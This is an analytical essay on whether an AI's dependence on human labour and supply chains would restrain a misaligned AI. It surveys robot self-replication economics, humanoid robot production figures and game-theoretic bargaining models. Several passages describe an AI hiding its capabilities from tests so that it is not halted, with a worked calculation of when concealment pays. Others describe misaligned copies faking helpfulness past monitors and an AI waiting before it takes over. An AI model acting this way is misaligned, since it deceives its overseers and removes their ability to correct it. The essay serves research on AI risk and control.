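Forethought's paper considers robots building robots. It supposes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and earns 200 per cent of its price in a year. If owners spent all of those earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double in months, and outside investment could make it grow faster still. The calculation shows that money would not be the obstacle, but not that mines, gearbox makers and chip factories could keep up.

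Binder's model includes those suppliers. It uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with how much equipment each one has. Von Neumann also devised a way to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow by reinvesting its own output. For an economy with a single product, the rate would be

(1 − *a*) ÷ *k*

where *a* is the share of output that production uses up and *k* is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If *a* were 0.5 and *k* were 0.7, which are invented numbers, the economy could double in slightly less than a year. With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

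People cannot come close to this today because a new factory needs new workers, who cannot be manufactured. In Binder's economy, robots are one more product. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow, because they are a small share of total output. Growth would be slower at the start than in later doublings. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, and robot production would climb from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

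The model assumes complete automation, so it shows how fast an economy could grow after closure but doesn't help predict when closure will come. The small share of output that goes to chips is a misleading measure of dependence, for the same reason that tonnes are. In Binder's account, the growing economy belongs to companies and governments that want to be richer or stronger than their rivals. They would build the AI's industrial base for their own reasons, much as they now build its data centres.

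*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a far slower timetable for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for machines. In the paper's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as cognitive work, and the world's AI computing grows by about a fifth each year. Cognitive work can be automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

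Those dates deserve little weight. The example puts the whole world's AI computing in 2025 at 10^22 operations a year, but a single recent Nvidia chip at peak speed would do about eight times that many in a year. The figure would be more sensible as operations per second. With that change, physical work in the model would be automated in less than six years. The example therefore gives little support to Lee's median of fifty years, although Lee's practical arguments do not depend on it.

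### The indicators at the end of 2026

Over the next few years, Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids factories make, and Lee would watch the robots' numbers, abilities, cost and ease of repair. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

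Shipments of humanoid robots have risen rapidly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint's later count of over 38,000 in nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Other counts differ considerably; ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one of 19,100 for the first half and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. By any of these counts, production is growing much faster than yearly doubling would require.

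Forecasters expect growth in humanoid robot output to slow down. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts output of just over 510,000 a year by 2030, with growth of nearly 95 per cent a year. If that rate continued, output would reach 100 million a year around 2038, slightly later than Cotra's timeline and much earlier than Lee's.

The robots' uses are less impressive. More than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots together. Both shares had risen, and some companies were using humanoids on production lines for electronics and car parts. But Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Robots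 that perform in parks do not have to be as cheap or reliable as the workers they would replace in factories.

Specialised machines still do nearly all the industrial work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots in use, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. The Federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate of growth, annual installations would take about ten years to double. This, along with TSMC's growing workforce, looks much more like Lee's future of fixed robots with people beside them than like an economy about to run itself.

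Robot prices are moving in Cotra's favour. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Evidence on robot hands is mixed. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests better software can partly make up for crude hands. But Tesla has put about 50 actuators (motors and similar devices) in each hand of its current robot, so it apparently thinks simple grippers will not be enough.

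What matters most to Lee's argument is how long a robot works before it breaks, and shipments and prices do not measure that. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had made 20,000 humanoids by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company said that mass production and long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges from building a working prototype.

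By Lee's own test, the rise in numbers should move him some way towards Cotra's view, but not very far until many more humanoids are doing paid work in factories and staying in service for years. Whether humanoids start to build humanoids is also worth watching. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure AI, another American company, both plan production lines that use robots. Such lines would raise closure in assembly, the step closest to von Neumann's machine picking finished parts out of the sea, but the gearboxes and chips would still come from factories that people run.

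## Whether dependence on humans restrains an AI

While people still run the factories that make chips and gearboxes, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a forum post, calls this "mass suicide" and concludes that intelligent AI systems would choose to cooperate with people. Lo and Zhao quote an earlier version of the idea from the English writer Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on animals.

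Readers of the post were unconvinced. One pointed out that Uber needs human drivers to make money but has still tried to develop driverless cars. Others mentioned horses, whose numbers collapsed once cars were better, and livestock, which people need but keep in conditions nobody would choose. The post likens killing off humanity to destroying the mitochondria that supply human cells with energy. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) points out that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary.

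The poster eventually agreed that AI systems would stop needing people, though only after slow progress in robotics. The poster expected that by then the systems would be too intelligent and compassionate to want to kill anyone. That may be true, but the argument relies on the systems' goals rather than their need for people.

Dependence on humans would restrain a misaligned AI if it gave the AI a lasting reason not to turn on them. If that reason disappears once machines can do people's work, dependence only delays the AI. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of when machines will be able to do that work are decades apart.

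Even an AI's complete dependence on humans would protect them better from extermination than from conquest. The Spaniards in Mexico depended on native labour, but that labour was one of the rewards they fought for. A conqueror can also misjudge which losses he can survive. William Walker knew he depended on the transit company's steamers, but still made an enemy of its owner.

### What an uncaring AI would pay for help

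Mohseni treats the relationship as a bargain over one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI population gets the rest. The outcome depends mainly on five quantities:

- κ, the AI's capability, is how much of whatever it wants it can produce from one unit of resources.
- θ, its independence, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human help. It runs from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none).
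- x̄ is the share that people must receive to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
- x_h is the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI.
- α, its alignment, is the weight it gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all, so α is 0. If it gives them a large enough share to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). If it goes without them, it produces κθ. It therefore gains from human help only if x is less than 1 − θ. A deal that leaves both sides better off is possible only if

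θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI gets more out of human help but can also do proportionately more without it.

If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth as much to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.2. If x̄ is no larger, the limit on θ is 0.8. An AI with θ at 0.7 could give people up to 0.3 of all resources and still gain. With θ at 0.9, it would give them at most 0.1. Mohseni measures human welfare in this example as 1 − e^(−5x). With θ at 0.9, welfare would be at most 0.39, compared with 0.632 before AI.

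People may not get a good deal even where one is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only enough to keep them working or to make refusal no better than acceptance, whichever is more. Suppose people need 5% of resources to keep working, and a breakdown in relations would halve their welfare. The AI could then leave them with half their former welfare, even if it could produce nothing without them.

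Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first posted in November 2025, is more hopeful about an AI that lives off human output. Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that wants zinc, which people own, and is too strong for them to punish. If it takes everything, it gets a large amount S at once but a smaller amount R in each later period, because people have little reason to mine more. If it taxes them, it gets T every period. Taxing is the better choice if

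δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value of the next period's zinc relative to this period's. With S at 100, T at 40 and R at 10, the AI will tax people if it values the next period at least two thirds as much as the present one. Thompson expects an AI with backups and no natural lifespan to be patient. Training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend for safety, could therefore make a powerful one more likely to rob people.

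People would do better if they could move to the territory of a rival AI, because each AI would then have to limit what it took. Producing only enough to live on might also protect them from an AI that had only one chance to take anything, since it would find little to steal and might pay them in advance to produce more. This would work only if the AI could not force people to produce. Thompson borrows the idea from a study of bandits and their victims in precolonial west central Africa.

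In the taxation case, the AI has already conquered people, and Thompson accepts that the arrangement might amount to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, education and medical care when these raised output. This gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

Thompson's argument also requires human labour to remain valuable. In a footnote, Thompson defends this by arguing from comparative advantage that the AI might have better uses for its computing time, like Salib and Goldstein's AI that pays people to do repairs. But if the AI's own robots could mine 60 a period after it had taken the mines, taxes of 40 would never be worth waiting for, however patient the AI was. Mohseni adds that comparative advantage shows only that people contribute something. To stay as well off as before, they have to contribute more than the share they need.

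Valuable workers can also fare badly. On Hispaniola, Spanish counts of the native population fell from about 60,000 in 1508 to about 26,000 in 1514, before smallpox reached the island. Overwork and hunger were among the causes, although the settlers relied on these people to mine their gold and grow their food. No settler could be sure of keeping the workers assigned to him, so he gained little by sparing them, and slave raiders brought replacements from the Bahamas. A single AI that ruled everyone would have a stronger reason to look after its workers, but several competing AI systems might behave more like the settlers.

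### Suppliers who can be replaced

An AI might need people in general but easily manage without any particular group of them. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. Suppliers have leverage only at a chokepoint, where one of them, or a group acting together, controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

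The Mamluks treated their suppliers much as this predicts. Baybars courted the foreign rulers who could have closed a recruiting route, but simply taxed Egypt's farmers.

ASML is the clearest chokepoint in the AI supply chain, but if it stopped selling lithography machines, an AI with plenty of chips might not be affected for years. Cutting off electricity would work much faster, but no single supplier controls it, so power workers could stop a widely dispersed AI only by acting together, as the Dutch railway workers did in 1944.

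A chokepoint mainly benefits whoever controls it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. The elite stays better off than before until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the elite. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much sooner. Governments that kept control of chips to restrain AI would have similar power over their own citizens.

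Competition between AI systems would raise the price of human help, but only up to the value of that help. If θ were 0.95, human help would be worth 5 per cent of all resources, and people could not get more than that even in a bidding war.

People who rely on AI may also hesitate to withhold its supplies. *The AI apocalypse myth* assumes that humanity can manage perfectly well without AI, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may be able to switch off a system but have no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for switching to the fallbacks.

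### Deals with an AI that is getting stronger

Suppose people and an AI have a deal that suits both, but both know that the AI will soon need people less. Mohseni analyses this situation in two periods. After the first period, people can halt the AI's development and keep the current terms. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger.

Suppose the present deal is worth 10 to each side, and further development could give people 15 and the AI 85. The AI would like to promise people 15, but once it is stronger it could get away with giving them 5. If people expect that, they should halt development, and both sides lose what they could have gained. A binding promise would solve the problem, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

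In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that commitment problems are especially likely in a conflict between people and AI. Mistakes about which side would win are also especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

An AI that expects people to halt it when it becomes too capable also has a reason to seem less capable. In Mohseni's model, it hides its abilities if it would lose less by doing so than it expects to gain. The expected gain is the value of being allowed to continue multiplied by the chance that tests miss the deception. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 30 per cent of such attempts, the AI will hide its abilities whenever it would lose less than 70 by doing so. An aligned AI might do the same if it valued continuing, so concealment would not prove that an AI was misaligned.

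Dependence on people gives a misaligned AI one more reason to wait before trying to take over, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Good behaviour by an AI that needs people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed them.

### Repairs as a reward for helping

Dependence might favour helpful AI even if no AI planned ahead, provided that helpful models multiplied faster than others. Lo and Zhao model how this could happen. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people or spends all of them on multiplying. Unhelpful copies therefore multiply faster in normal times.

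Copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, for example because of a flaw in the weights or a loss of power. They then need someone to restore them. If people mainly restore copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. A lineage that never helped would grow quickly until the first shared failure and then lose almost all its copies.

The share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

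*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*) ÷ (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *p* is the chance of a common failure in each cycle, and *h* is the AI's capacity to restore its own copies, as a fraction of people's capacity to do so. People restore a share *s* of the helpful copies and 1 − *s* of the others, so *s* measures how well they can tell them apart.

With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a cost of 10 per cent, selection favours helping 20 per cent of the time if people restore only the right copies and the AI cannot repair itself. Helping disappears if *s* falls to about 0.86. It also disappears, however well people choose, once the AI's capacity for self-repair reaches about 20 per cent of theirs. On these numbers, an AI lineage could stop benefiting from helpfulness long before it was independent.

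Rewards in normal times can do much more. If people give helpful copies enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours copies that always help. Customers already do something like this when they pay for a useful model, though they can reward only the helpfulness they see.

Several things could weaken the incentive without any sudden breakthrough in self-repair:

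- The AI population might outgrow people's capacity to restore it. Suppose self-repair is at 5 per cent of human capacity per copy. If the number of copies quadruples and people's total capacity stays the same, the figure rises to about 20 per cent. This applies to replacing hardware more than to repairing software, since one patch can serve every copy.
- A lineage might find it cheaper to invest in self-repair than to earn help from people. In the model, selection then switches from one to the other abruptly.
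- People might stop checking which copies deserve help, because checking costs something and everyone shares the benefits.

Lo and Zhao treat willingness to check as a heritable human trait, so people who do not check gradually outnumber those who do. That would take human generations, each as long as 25 to 120 AI training cycles, so it is probably too slow to matter. Competition between companies could have the same effect much faster, though Lo and Zhao do not model companies.

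The model's most reassuring result is that, under its assumptions, an AI that cannot repair itself at all cannot reduce the human population to zero. If such an AI harms people, they have less capacity to restore it, so common failures shrink the AI population and people recover. Dependence on humans restrains this AI rather than delaying it, but only after people have already suffered, and only while it cannot repair itself.

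When AI can repair itself, the outcome can depend on luck. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. In one of the other simulations, the AI population grew so fast, because there were too few early failures, that the human population declined before AI became helpful enough.

All these results assume that copies in a lineage decide independently whether to help. That fits badly with the experiment in which 16 copies of a model all chose the same server. If every copy made the same choice each time, a lineage would do best by always helping or never helping. With the numbers above and no self-repair, people would then have to sort copies correctly more than 99 per cent of the time for helping to be the better strategy. Lo and Zhao also define alignment by behaviour, so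 their results do not cover a model that helps until it no longer needs repairs. They acknowledge that the quantities are hard to estimate and do not offer the thresholds as forecasts.

Punishment has similar limits. In another of their examples, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. Genuinely helpful copies grow fastest if a copy judged unhelpful loses between about 12 and 56 per cent of its growth. Selfish copies grow fastest under a lighter penalty, and fakers under a heavier one, because evaluators still penalise some helpful copies by mistake but not good fakes.

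Mohseni finds that punishment works only if the expected penalty is at least as large as what aligned models give up. Suppose aligned models leave 20 per cent of resources to people and misaligned models leave nothing. If monitors catch half the misaligned models and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, so misaligned models spread. Confiscating half would raise the penalty to 25 per cent and stop them. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, confiscating half no longer stops the spread once misaligned models make up more than a fifth of that population.

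### When an AI no longer needs people

At full independence, θ is 1, and everything an AI leaves to people reduces what it can do for its own goal. Leaving them x_h costs it κx_h of output, while people gain welfare of 0.632. For the AI to prefer this to leaving them nothing, its alignment must be at least

α ≥ κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.632)

The minimum alignment approaches 1 as capability grows. With x_h at 0.2, it is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units for human welfare and the AI's output, so an alignment of 0.97 has no meaning outside the model.

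That trend depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value of extra resources to it keeps rising relative to their value to people. If AI made people's resources ten times more productive while κ rose from 10 to 100, x_h would fall to 0.02 and the minimum would stay at 0.76. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether real AI systems will have such goals.

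People could still protect themselves by threatening to damage the AI. In the example, they would have to threaten more than 20 per cent of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources. If they could destroy 30 per cent now and the AI became ten times as capable, the same damage would come to only 3 per cent.

Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that as AI systems become more capable, they will become more independent, gain bargaining power, and lose less from conflict, while people will lose more. These assumptions are reasonable, but some economists think that new jobs for people could keep appearing, in which case AI might always need some human help.

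Barnett (2024) argues the opposite in the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, saying that as human labour matters less, AI systems will find it easier to harm people but will also have less reason to. He compares this to the position of hunter-gatherers today, who rarely get in the way of anyone's plans, so hardly anyone has a motive to attack them. He considers the objection that people destroy wild animals' habitats without ill will, and answers that humans, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and may be able to enhance their own abilities. He adds that AI systems might adopt norms that protect the weak, since each may one day face a more capable successor.

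In the same discussion, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that negotiation would not help people for long, because war would become less risky for AI systems and people would have less to offer for peace. Eventually, AI systems might offer only a painless death in return for not resisting. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI able to get everything it wants without taking anything from people would leave them no worse off. But an AI that could outbid people for land and energy would harm them without starting a war. Hunter-gatherers are a worrying precedent, because they lost most of their land to farmers who neither feared them nor needed their labour.

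Barnett's argument also leaves a dangerous period just after AI systems become able to survive without people. He accepts that if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have good reason to oppose them. During this period, humans would be in the same position as those hunter-gatherers. AI systems would no longer need them, but humans would still own the data centres, command the armies and be able to switch AI systems off.

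The delay gives people time to prepare for that period. Mohseni recommends using the delay to find reliable ways to verify an AI's alignment, give AI systems goals that limited resources can satisfy, and make enforceable agreements while people can still halt development. Like Cotra, Mohseni also recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is.
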